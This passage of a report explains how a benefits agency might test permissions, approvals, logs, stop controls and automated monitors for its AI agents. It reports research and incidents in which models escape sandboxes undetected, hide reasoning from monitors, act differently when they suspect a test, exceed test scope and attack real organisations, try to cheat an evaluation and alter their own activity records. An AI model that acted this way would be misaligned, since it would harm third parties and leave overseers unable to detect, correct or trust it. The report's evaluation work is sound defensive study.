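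The agent passes if every prohibited attempt fails and every permitted one works. The permitted attempts rule out a broken account, which would block everything. The evidence to keep is the dated export, the list of attempts, and the rejection messages from the payment system and the database.

A typical mistake is to pass an agent because it declined a request to delete a record. The refusal shows only how the model responded to that request. It might respond differently to other wording or to instructions hidden in a claimant's letter. Some agents also work through an officer's account. Such an agent may use all the officer's powers even though its own account looks tightly restricted.

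### Intervention points

Approval rules can vary a lot within one organisation. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) explains that developers typically build approval steps into each application, often as fixed rules. An agency with twenty agents could end up with twenty versions of its rule on refusals, and with approval records scattered across the agents.

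Cheng and Cheng propose a shared component that handles approvals for every agent. When an agent reaches a decision that needs a person, it sends the component a request with the state of the task, the proposed action, its confidence and any constraints. The component finds someone in the right role, passes them the request and returns their answer to the agent, which then continues.

This would let an assessor inspect the agency's thresholds in one place. But the agent still has to send the request. If it misclassifies a refusal as a routine closure, the shared component will receive no request to pass on. The case system should therefore also enforce the pause by rejecting any refusal without a matching approval.

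To find out whether it does, the assessor uses the agent's account to submit refusals of fictional claims:

- with no approval
- with an approval that belongs to another claim
- with a genuine approval, but after changing the reason that the officer approved
- with an approval request that nobody has answered by the deadline

The agent passes if none of these refusals takes effect and every claim stays in the queue for an officer. The assessor should keep a copy of each claim's status before and after the attempt, with times from the case system. The assessor should also run a short database query to check that no real refusal from the past month took effect before an officer approved it.

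An assessor who checks only the approval screen may wrongly pass the agent. The screen may show "awaiting approval" when the letter is already in the post or the agent has already suspended the claim. In Cheng and Cheng's design, an agent can continue after "human or automated evaluation", so the record must show whether a person or software gave each approval. An assessor can also compare the approvals with the staff rota and ask about any from an officer who was on leave.

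Cheng and Cheng also suggest that an organisation may be able to safely automate types of action that people repeatedly approve. The agency should first plant errors to check that the people approving these actions notice mistakes.

### Records

A good record lets someone who wasn't there work out what the agent did to a claim, on whose instructions, and with which version of the model. The assessor can test this by giving a colleague the records of 20 past cases and asking them to reconstruct each one.

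The assessor then compares the reconstruction with sources that the agent can't write to, such as the payment ledger and the mail system. The comparison has to run in both directions, because the agent's record may include a letter that nobody sent or omit a payment that the agent made. An omitted payment is usually more serious, and the assessor can't find it from the agent's record alone, so has to start from the ledger.

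The records pass if every change in the ledger matches one entry in the records, every recorded change appears in the ledger, and each change can be traced to a specific agent and the person responsible for it. The assessor should keep both exports and a list of any mismatches.

A check that relies on an agent's own summary of its work can wrongly pass, because the summary may be clear and look complete but still be wrong. It is also easy to lose track of which agent did what when one delegates to another. If an agent asks a second agent to look up a claimant's wages, the log may show only that "system" opened the payroll file. Each agent needs its own account, and every request has to include the case number.

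Buscemi and colleagues expect logs to be tamper-evident. One common way to achieve this is a hash chain, in which the software calculates a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each entry and the fingerprint before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *e*ᵢ is the entry, *h*ᵢ is its fingerprint and H is the function that calculates the fingerprint. If someone edits an old entry, the stored fingerprints no longer match the recalculated ones. The assessor can test this by altering an entry in a copy of the log and running the verification program. An administrator who controls the whole log could still recalculate every fingerprint, so the agency should send the latest one to its auditor each day. Even then, the chain can't establish that an entry was true when the software wrote it.

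Rerunning the agent is a poor substitute for a record. A language model may respond differently to the same claim, and by the time of an appeal the vendor may have retired the version that decided the claim.

### Recording what a person examined

The audit trail that Buscemi and colleagues describe covers the system's actions and decisions. Even with a perfect trail, an organisation could know nothing about its overseers except who signed and when.

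The design by Cheng and Cheng offers a way to record more about each human intervention: the condition that triggered it, the role of the person responsible, the kind of involvement, and the channel through which the request arrives. Involvement can mean approving an action, adding context or a correction, or monitoring without intervening. An agency that recorded these kinds of involvement separately would not count someone who only received a notification as having approved a payment.

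The channel used for an approval can help show what the officer saw. Cheng and Cheng propose sending urgent requests through messaging services such as Slack or SMS. An officer who approves a refusal by text message probably hasn't seen the payslip, unless another record shows that they opened it elsewhere.

To show what a person examined, the record needs more detail, and each detail supports only a limited conclusion.

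| What the agency records | What it supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The approver's login and role | An authorised account gave the approval | Whether its owner was at the keyboard |
| A copy of the screen | The information was available | Whether the officer read it |
| Documents opened, and for how long | The officer could have examined the payslip | Whether the officer was looking at it |
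| A view entered before seeing the recommendation | The AI's recommendation didn't shape that view | Whether the view rested on the documents |
| A correction, with a reason | The officer noticed that particular problem | Whether the officer would notice a different one |

The record should also contain a fingerprint of the exact proposal that the officer approved. If the agent changes the proposal afterwards, its fingerprint will no longer match the one in the record, and the case system can reject the approval.

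None of this proves that an officer was paying attention. A correction is the best evidence in the table, but an officer has nothing to correct when the agent's proposals are right, so the records of a careful officer and a careless one may look the same.

The design is also only a proposal by two individuals, not a recognised standard, so a supplier can't obtain a meaningful certificate of compliance with it. Cheng and Cheng suggest that it could work with emerging protocols for communication between agents, such as Agent-to-Agent (A2A), but a product that supports A2A doesn't necessarily record anything about the people who oversee it.

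### Stopping

The assessor should run a stop test at a busy time, without warning the officer on duty. The assessor waits until the agent is partway through several fictional claims, has delegated a wage check to another agent and has emails queued to send. The officer then has to stop everything.

The relevant stopping time runs from the officer's decision to the last change in any connected system, which may come long after the message "agent stopped" appears. If the agency's agent works around the clock, 100,000 actions a day is about 70 a minute, so a stop that meets a 60-second limit could still allow about 70 more actions.

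A stop control typically gets a false pass when its button halts one agent but the tasks that agent delegated continue. The second agent finishes the wage check and updates the claim, and the mail system sends the waiting emails. Many servers also run a program that restarts any software that stops unexpectedly, so the assessor should check again an hour later.

Revoking the agent's credentials is a stronger way to stop it, but it can also be incomplete. A delegated agent may have its own credentials, and an already open connection may keep working until it expires. The assessor should therefore keep sending requests through every open connection after the officer revokes access.

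A fast stop may also leave claims half finished, about 14 of them if each takes the agent five minutes. The agency could provide both an orderly pause, which lets the agent finish the claims it has started, and an emergency cut-off, which stops it immediately. An officer who finds that the agent is paying the wrong people shouldn't have to wait for it to finish, so the agency needs to test the cut-off as well as the pause.

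The agent passes if nothing changes in any connected system after the time limit, the agency can list every unfinished claim, and the agent stays off until an authorised person restarts it. The evidence is the times recorded by the payment, mail and case systems, and lists of the delegated tasks from before and after the stop.

The assessor should then ask staff to reverse a few of the agent's actions on the fictional claims, including a payment and a letter that have already gone out. The agency can estimate how long it would need to recover from a fault by multiplying the time each correction takes by the number of claims the fault might affect.

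Stopping the agent also sends its work back to people. At 12 minutes a case, the agency's ten reviewers can decide 300 cases a day, which leaves 3,700 waiting. An officer who knows this will hesitate to press the button. The agency should decide beforehand which payments continue automatically during a stop and where it will find extra staff. It should also make clear that nobody will blame the officer for a false alarm.

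### How little a clean sample rules out

Once the records are reliable, an assessor can check a random sample of actions for violations of the agency's rules. As with clean cases, if a sample of *n* actions contains no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 actions.

| Actions checked, with no violations | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | Violations still possible each day, at 100,000 actions |
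|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | about 1 |

The right-hand column gives the highest number of violations that the sample can't rule out, and the true number may be zero. "We checked 300 actions and found no violations" sounds much more reassuring than "there may be 1,000 violations a day", but both describe the same result. If the assessor finds one violation among the 300, the upper bound on the violation rate rises to about 1.6%.

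The 30,000 checks needed to bound the rate at 1 in 10,000 would take 167 hours at 20 seconds each, or nearly three days for all ten reviewers. The agency could spread the work over several months, but if the vendor replaced the model halfway through, the earlier checks would apply to a system no longer in use.

How the assessor draws the sample matters too. Checking all 25 actions in each of 12 claims is convenient and also makes 300, but a fault such as a misread payslip may spoil a whole claim. For that kind of fault, the assessor has made only 12 independent checks, and the upper bound is more than 20% of claims.

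For many rules, a program can check all 100,000 actions instead of a sample. It can search for awards above the limit, deletions, or refusals that took effect before approval. People can then focus on questions that need judgement, such as whether the agent had a good reason to treat a document as missing. The search covers only recorded actions, so the comparison with the payment ledger has to come first.

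### Rare and severe harm

Sampling is least useful for catching rare, serious mistakes. Suppose that once a day the agent sends a claimant's money to a fraudster's account. If reviewers sample 300 of the agent's 100,000 daily actions, they have a 0.3% chance of seeing that day's payment, so on average the agency would wait 333 days to find one. To have a 95% chance of finding it the same day, reviewers would have to read 95,000 actions, and the money would probably be gone by then.

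The agency can do far better by removing the agent's permission to change bank details. If the payment system rejects the assessor's attempts to change them from the agent's account, it should reject the agent's attempts too, however often it makes them. This evidence holds only if the assessor tried every route to the bank details and nobody has changed the permissions since, but both conditions are much easier to check than a rate of one in 100,000.

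Some actions that can cause harm are also part of the agent's job, so the agency can't prohibit them. For example, the agent has to be able to close abandoned claims, but it may close some wrongly because it misread a payslip. The agency can limit how many claims the agent closes. If the case system allows at most 50 automatic closures a day and sends the rest to officers, a fault can wrongly close no more than 50 claims a day. The agency still doesn't know the error rate, but it can set the limit low enough that staff could correct a full day's wrongful closures by the next morning.

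These limits create extra work for officers. On a day with 80 genuine closures, they must deal with 30 that the agent would have handled correctly. That is reasonable when a mistake could leave a family without money, but it would be excessive for a task such as sorting incoming mail, where checking a sample afterwards is enough.

### Microsoft's draft code and controls outside the model

Permissions and cut-offs restrict an agent from outside the AI model. Developers can also try to train the model itself to accept human control. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a draft code that Microsoft released on 14 September for its in-house AI models. Under the draft, these models would never resist correction or shutdown, would communicate in ways that people can understand, and would treat any violation of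 the code as a failure.

*微软开始强调“人类控制权* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, says that models must not widen the goals of their own tasks. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

The rule about failing a task is a good one. If developers reward an agent only for finishing its work, it may try to get around a blocked permission by looking for another account or asking another agent to help. A model that accepts the limit leaves fewer workarounds for the other controls to stop.

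But the code isn't yet evidence of how any product behaves. Microsoft AI has invited public comment on its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page document is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond, and THE Journal notes that Microsoft had not yet used it in training. The code covers only Microsoft's own models, so a buyer needs to ask which company's model an agent runs on.

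A buyer would find it hard to verify that a model accepts shutdown, even if it has been trained to. If the model accepted shutdown in all of 1,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.3%, and only for situations like those in the trials. An external control is easier to test because it shouldn't depend on the model's cooperation. The assessor can replace the model with a simple script that ignores every stop instruction and keeps sending payment requests. If the cut-off stops the script, it should also stop a model that ignores stop instructions and uses the same accounts and connections.

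A capable model might find a connection that the script doesn't try, so the agency should also hire security testers to look for ways around the cut-off. No external control can prevent all the harm an agent might do within its permissions, such as closing the wrong 50 claims. Training the agent is valuable there, because it has to choose well among the actions the software allows.

Huxiu argues that before banks and hospitals accept an agent, they will want permission limits, logs, audits, control over their data and the power to terminate the agent at any time, as well as a clever model. It also points to a business motive, since Microsoft hopes to supply these controls. A customer that buys both the model and the controls from Microsoft should run the script test itself, or pay someone with no stake in the sale to do it.

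## Checking oversight carried out by other AI systems

An agent can do harm without exceeding any of its limits, for example by closing the wrong claims. The hypothetical benefits agency's reviewers see only about 7% of cases, so the agency might use an automated monitor to watch the rest. The reviewers would then have to judge the monitor as well as the claims. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum performance for a monitor and ISO/IEC 42105 is only guidance, so the agency would have to set its own minimum.

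### Why agencies use automated monitors

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests advanced AI models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical monitoring arrangement, in which one advanced AI agent reviews another's actions and chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. A monitor can also be much simpler, such as a rule that puts on hold any award more than twice last month's.

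The main advantage of using AI for oversight is that it can check far more activity than people can. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for signs that a model had reached the internet when it shouldn't have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first scan picked out 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. At a minute each, one person would have needed about 4,000 years of full-time work to read all 481 million.

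A monitor can also check a payment just before it goes out, and it applies the same threshold every time. People are less consistent, and in Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, they caught far fewer of them than the monitor did.

Officers still have to choose the monitor's threshold, handle its alerts and review a sample of what it let through. The agency must also decide what happens when the monitor stops working. The agent should pause, and an assessor can test this by switching the monitor off while the agent works on fictional claims.

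### What to measure in a monitor

A monitor's detection rate is the share of harmful actions that it flags. The agency can estimate this by planting errors, as it does for its reviewers, and it can plant far more of them because software doesn't get tired. If it plants 300 errors and the monitor flags 270, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 86% to 93%. To check a monitor that looks for cheating in AISI's evaluations, AISI staff similarly compared its results with examples that people had found by hand. AISI treats the monitor's counts as a lower bound because the monitor may still miss some cheating.

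The false-alarm load is the number of harmless actions that the monitor flags and an officer has to examine. It can overwhelm an office even when the monitor is accurate. Suppose 100 of the agent's 100,000 daily actions are harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. Officers would receive 90 real alerts and 999 false ones a day. At two minutes each, the alerts would take about 36 hours, but the agency's ten reviewers have only about five hours a day to spare between them. Five hours is enough for 150 alerts, so if the monitor still caught 90 harmful actions, it could wrongly flag only about 60 harmless ones a day, or 0.06% of them.

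Officers who receive eleven false alarms for every real one will also start dismissing alerts without reading them. The agency should plant errors that the monitor is certain to flag, and measure how many of those alerts the officers dismiss.

The delay runs from the agent's action until a person intervenes. A monitor that holds each action until someone has checked it prevents the harm, but a false alarm then delays a claimant's payment. If the monitor only reports, the agent keeps running, and when an alert sent at 6 p.m. isn't read until 8 the next morning, the agent will have taken another 58,000 actions.

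The monitor may also fail on the same cases as the agent, which an average detection rate can hide. The number of errors that get through depends on how often the monitor misses the errors this particular agent makes:

P(error gets through) = P(agent errs) × P(monitor misses it, given that the agent erred)

Suppose the agent misreads the payslip in 1% of its 4,000 daily cases, or 40 cases, and the vendor's tests show that the monitor misses 10% of errors. If the two systems fail independently, four misread payslips a day get past the monitor. But if the monitor runs on the same model and misreads 80% of those 40 payslips, 32 get past it. The agency can detect this by testing whether the monitor misses more of the agent's actual errors than of errors made by officers or by a different model. It can reduce the problem by giving the monitor separate evidence, such as payroll records.

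All of this assumes that the monitor sees the agent's activity. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in monitoring. Automated filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. An agency can look for such gaps every day by comparing the number of actions in its own systems with the number the monitor checked.

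The share of harmful actions that the monitor and the officers together stop is roughly the product of three rates: the monitor's coverage, its detection rate, and the share of real alerts that officers handle correctly and in time. If these are 95%, 90% and 75%, about 64% of harmful actions are stopped. About a third would still succeed, even if the supplier's claim of "90% detection" is true.

### AISI's December 2026 results

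*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) used 25 expert interviews to assess how AI oversight was likely to change. It projected that the foundations of oversight would erode unless someone intervened. AISI then tracked this in its tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor an agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

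凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an experiment in which models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm. The figure was below 15% for models AISI had tested earlier, and 32% for the newest model in the tests, whose developer AISI didn't name.

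For these numbers, AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off and counted only the model's escape attempts. The model refused in 64% of all runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of the runs there ended in an unnoticed escape. But some of the attempts may have failed, so the monitor missed at least 45% of the successful ones. Newer models may be better at escaping, better at avoiding notice, or both, and a buyer would want to know how much each contributed to the rise from 15%.

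The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. This suggests that tight permissions help an agency by making an agent easier to monitor, as well as by restricting what it can do. An agent that has to take many unusual steps to do harm is easier to notice than one that can do it in a single ordinary step.

AISI also studied how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes. Many steps in a benefits claim are probably easier than the 40-minute problems, so an agent could get them wrong without writing anything for a monitor to read. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers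 told them to, though they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

Developers have reported similar changes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". OpenAI's agents also tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of internal work, according to 凤凰网科技, though their reasoning remained transparent when they did so. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself.

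A government buyer may not see a model's reasoning at all. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Anthropic could return the full reasoning to the customer, while OpenAI provided only summaries. Google showed the full text in its own console, but customers' software received only a cryptographic signature. A monitor that performed well on the full text in a laboratory may do worse on a summary, so the agency should test the monitor on the text it will receive in use.

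Overseeing an agent through its chain of thought requires two kinds of evidence, even when the monitor can read the full text. A chain of thought is "faithful" if it reflects the computation that produced the decision, and "monitorable" if a monitor can use it to detect misconduct. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) traces a sequence from a model's internal computation to its reasoning, its actions and the monitor, and finds separate limits at each link. A supplier that shows its monitor catches bad plans in the reasoning text therefore hasn't shown that the agent always writes its plans down.

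### When a model recognises a test

A test predicts how an agent will behave at work only if the agent behaves the same way in both settings. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching them.

Mythos 5.2's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 96% of tests, which doesn't establish that it can tell tests from real work. If its reasoning also mentioned the possibility in 95% of real jobs, it would be guessing, like a reviewer who rejects right and wrong cases equally often. Evaluators have to measure the rate in both tests and real work to find out.

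A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters mainly if it changes what the model does. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal state during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, it linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, up from 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. This is a good objection, because if a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, its results make it look better than it is, and nobody can correct them without knowing by how much.

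One advantage an agency has over the laboratories is a steady supply of real work to copy. It can put fictional claims into the agent's normal queue, in the normal format and with the usual untidy scans. It can then compare the agent's behaviour on these with its behaviour on real claims that officers have checked independently. If the agent makes far fewer mistakes on the fictional claims, the agency shouldn't rely on the test.

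### Incidents during testing

In several incidents in 2026, monitoring missed problems or caught them late. In one of AISI's cyber-security evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the most serious case the model tried to get malicious code into software that an outsider maintained. No real-world harm resulted.

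AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming most of its work around the end of September: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations. If a specialist institute added real-time monitoring only after an incident, an ordinary agency shouldn't assume its supplier already provides it.

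Researchers at AISI then repeated the evaluation in simulation to find out why the model had acted this way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that, in its reasoning, the model often treated the people it was targeting as part of the simulation and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

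A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may fail to flag bad behaviour if the reasoning includes a plausible excuse. An assessor also can't test an agent by asking what it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An agency should likewise investigate a wrongly closed claim even if the agent logged the claim as a test.

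Four other incidents occurred in cyber-security evaluations that an outside partner had built for Anthropic. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a faulty configuration had connected it to the open internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had missed, which staff came across in August while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then ran the search of 481 million records, which found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

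The larger search is reassuring about coverage, but it is weaker evidence about detection. It found all four known incidents, which a search that finds only about half of such incidents could also have done (the 95% lower bound is 47%), and Anthropic already knew about all four when it designed the search. Anthropic also used Claude to review Claude's behaviour, so the reviewer may share the blind spots of the models under review. Anthropic could have learned more by planting a few hundred fictional incidents among the records and counting how many the search found.

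The fourth incident dates from January 2026, so at least six months passed before Anthropic found it. An agency should therefore record when a harmful action happened, when the monitor flagged it and when a person responded.

A configuration error had made another cyber-security evaluation impossible to solve. The model was so persistent in trying to cheat that it attempted to reach AISI's evaluation systems from outside, which set off a security alert but caused no damage. An agency should have its monitor report any case in which an agent is blocked from an action and then tries another way of doing the same thing. Such attempts are easy to count, and they reveal a problem even when they all fail.

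### Chains of agents

Monitoring becomes harder when agents from several organisations work together. Suppose the benefits agency's agent asks a payroll company's agent for a claimant's wages, and a mailing contractor's agent sends the decision letter. Another company supplies the monitor. If the claimant wrongly receives a refusal, the cause could lie with any of the four organisations, or with a misunderstanding between two of them.

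Nannini and colleagues list transparency across such chains among the problems that Europe's draft standards only partly address. Legal scholars they cite argue that the AI Act assumes a distinct product with stable risks and fixed roles for the companies involved, which fits poorly with agents that adapt and delegate. Even a single agent can involve two companies with different legal duties, one for the underlying model and one for the agent. Nannini and colleagues think a high-risk agent can't comply if nobody can trace how its behaviour drifts, so compliance would be harder still for a chain of agents. A standard could require an agency to trace every wrong refusal to its source, but nobody can yet measure compliance with that requirement if one of the agents changed and its owner told no one.

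This is true of some parts of a chain, but an agency can already check others.

| Part of the chain | Can the agency check it today? | How, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted, and with whose permission | Yes | Separate accounts, a case number on every request, and the same permission and stop tests as for a single agent |
| What one agent passed to another | Yes, if the contracts allow it | Each company's record of the same message, which should match |
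| What reached the claimant | Yes | The payment ledger and copies of letters |
| How many known errors the monitor flags | Yes | Planted errors, including some that start with the payroll company's agent |
| Whether another company's agent has changed | Partly | A fixed set of fictional claims, run every night, reveals different results but not their cause |
| Why an agent acted as it did | No | Current evidence doesn't establish that reasoning text reflects the computation behind a decision |
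| How often the whole chain will fail in unfamiliar cases | No | Agents influence one another, so nobody can work this out from their separate error rates |

A standard could therefore begin with identities, messages, outcomes and planted errors, and leave causes and predictions until someone has a reliable way to measure them. Even the basic records are often missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research, some of them from the idea to the finished paper. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but they had released the random seeds or activity records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. These are research projects, not government suppliers, but a buyer should still ask for the records before signing a contract.

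The last row of the table matters most for safety. If five agents each independently made a serious mistake in 1% of cases, about 4.9% of cases would contain at least one mistake. In a chain, the mistakes may well not be independent, because each agent works from what the others pass on and may copy a mistake or a shortcut.

Testing each agent on its own wouldn't reveal this, so the benefits agency could test its whole chain in a separate copy of the system. One scripted agent would mark claims as "income verified" without opening the payslip, and the assessor would count how many of the other agents began to do the same. If the monitor is an AI agent that reads the others' messages, the assessor should also check whether it becomes more lenient.

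### How far to rely on a monitor

The case for automated monitoring is strongest where the alternative is no review. If nobody will look at 93% of the benefits agency's cases, a monitor that catches half the errors in them is a large improvement, provided its false alarms don't take officers away from the refusals they already review.

The case for an AI monitor is much weaker when it would replace a person's approval or a firm limit. AISI's results suggest that an unchanged monitor can become less effective when the supplier installs a more capable model. Its performance in tests may also not carry over to real work. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that "their efficacy and limits are poorly understood". The agency should keep its ban on changing bank details and its human approval of refusals, and use the monitor for actions that would otherwise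 go unchecked.

Using a different company's model as the monitor is sensible but doesn't guarantee independence, because the two models may have learned from similar data and may both struggle with the same blurred scan. A related problem arises when models help build their own tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the software for their own evaluations, and warns that a model with bad aims could sabotage the tools meant to test it. A more ordinary risk is that a model that misunderstands a rule could write the same misunderstanding into the test.

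### What outside assessors need

METR's two recent reviews of Anthropic show how much an assessor's access can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment (aims or behaviour their developers didn't intend) was low. The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight" and expect different terms for future reviews.

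Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models and evaluates those monitors. METR reviewed the report but had only Anthropic's internal version of it. An assessor with only the report can judge whether the company's account makes sense, but can't test a monitor or look for incidents that the company missed. Anthropic could also veto publication of METR's review. It didn't, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept its conclusions.

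METR had much more access for its November review of another section, and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the removed material. METR agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The second review's terms are the better model for a government contract because they let readers tell when something important is missing.

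*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators test how reliably monitors flag harmful behaviour, including behaviour that agents try to conceal, and whether people review it quickly enough to prevent harm. They would also examine the rules that send some activity to a stronger monitor and some to a weaker one. For a benefits agency, an assessor would need:

- the monitor's settings, and the rules that decide what it checks
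- complete records of the agent's activity, including everything the monitor let through
- every incident, near miss and false alarm, with the times of the action, the alert and the response
- permission to plant errors in the live system without warning the supplier or the officers on duty
- the right to publish the conclusions and to say when the supplier has withheld something

Suppliers reasonably worry that a detailed description of a monitor could help someone evade it, and that sharing the records could expose claimants' private information. An assessor can address both concerns by working on the agency's own systems, using fictional claims where possible, and publishing detection rates without the methods behind them. These concerns don't justify withholding incident data from the assessor. Anthropic discovered its fourth incident because staff were gathering transcripts for METR,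 an outside organization, so the request was useful before METR had read anything.

Time and money are harder to find. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rapid development and rising computing costs are straining the researchers who evaluate advanced models. A benefits agency can't investigate how OpenAI or Anthropic trains a model, so it will depend on specialists and on what developers publish. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers regularly report a small set of indicators, so that outsiders can track whether their models are becoming harder to monitor. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out plans to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, but AISI isn't seeking to make those practices mandatory.

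The agency can arrange unannounced tests without waiting for a standard. An assessor could plant five errors a day for 60 working days, at random times, some in the agent's own work and some in what it receives from the payroll company. Only one senior official would know the schedule. The 300 results would be enough to estimate the monitor's detection rate to within about four percentage points, and would also show the usual delay before an officer responds. The assessor should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the agent's model or the monitor's, and the agency should send more of the agent's work to people until the new results are in.
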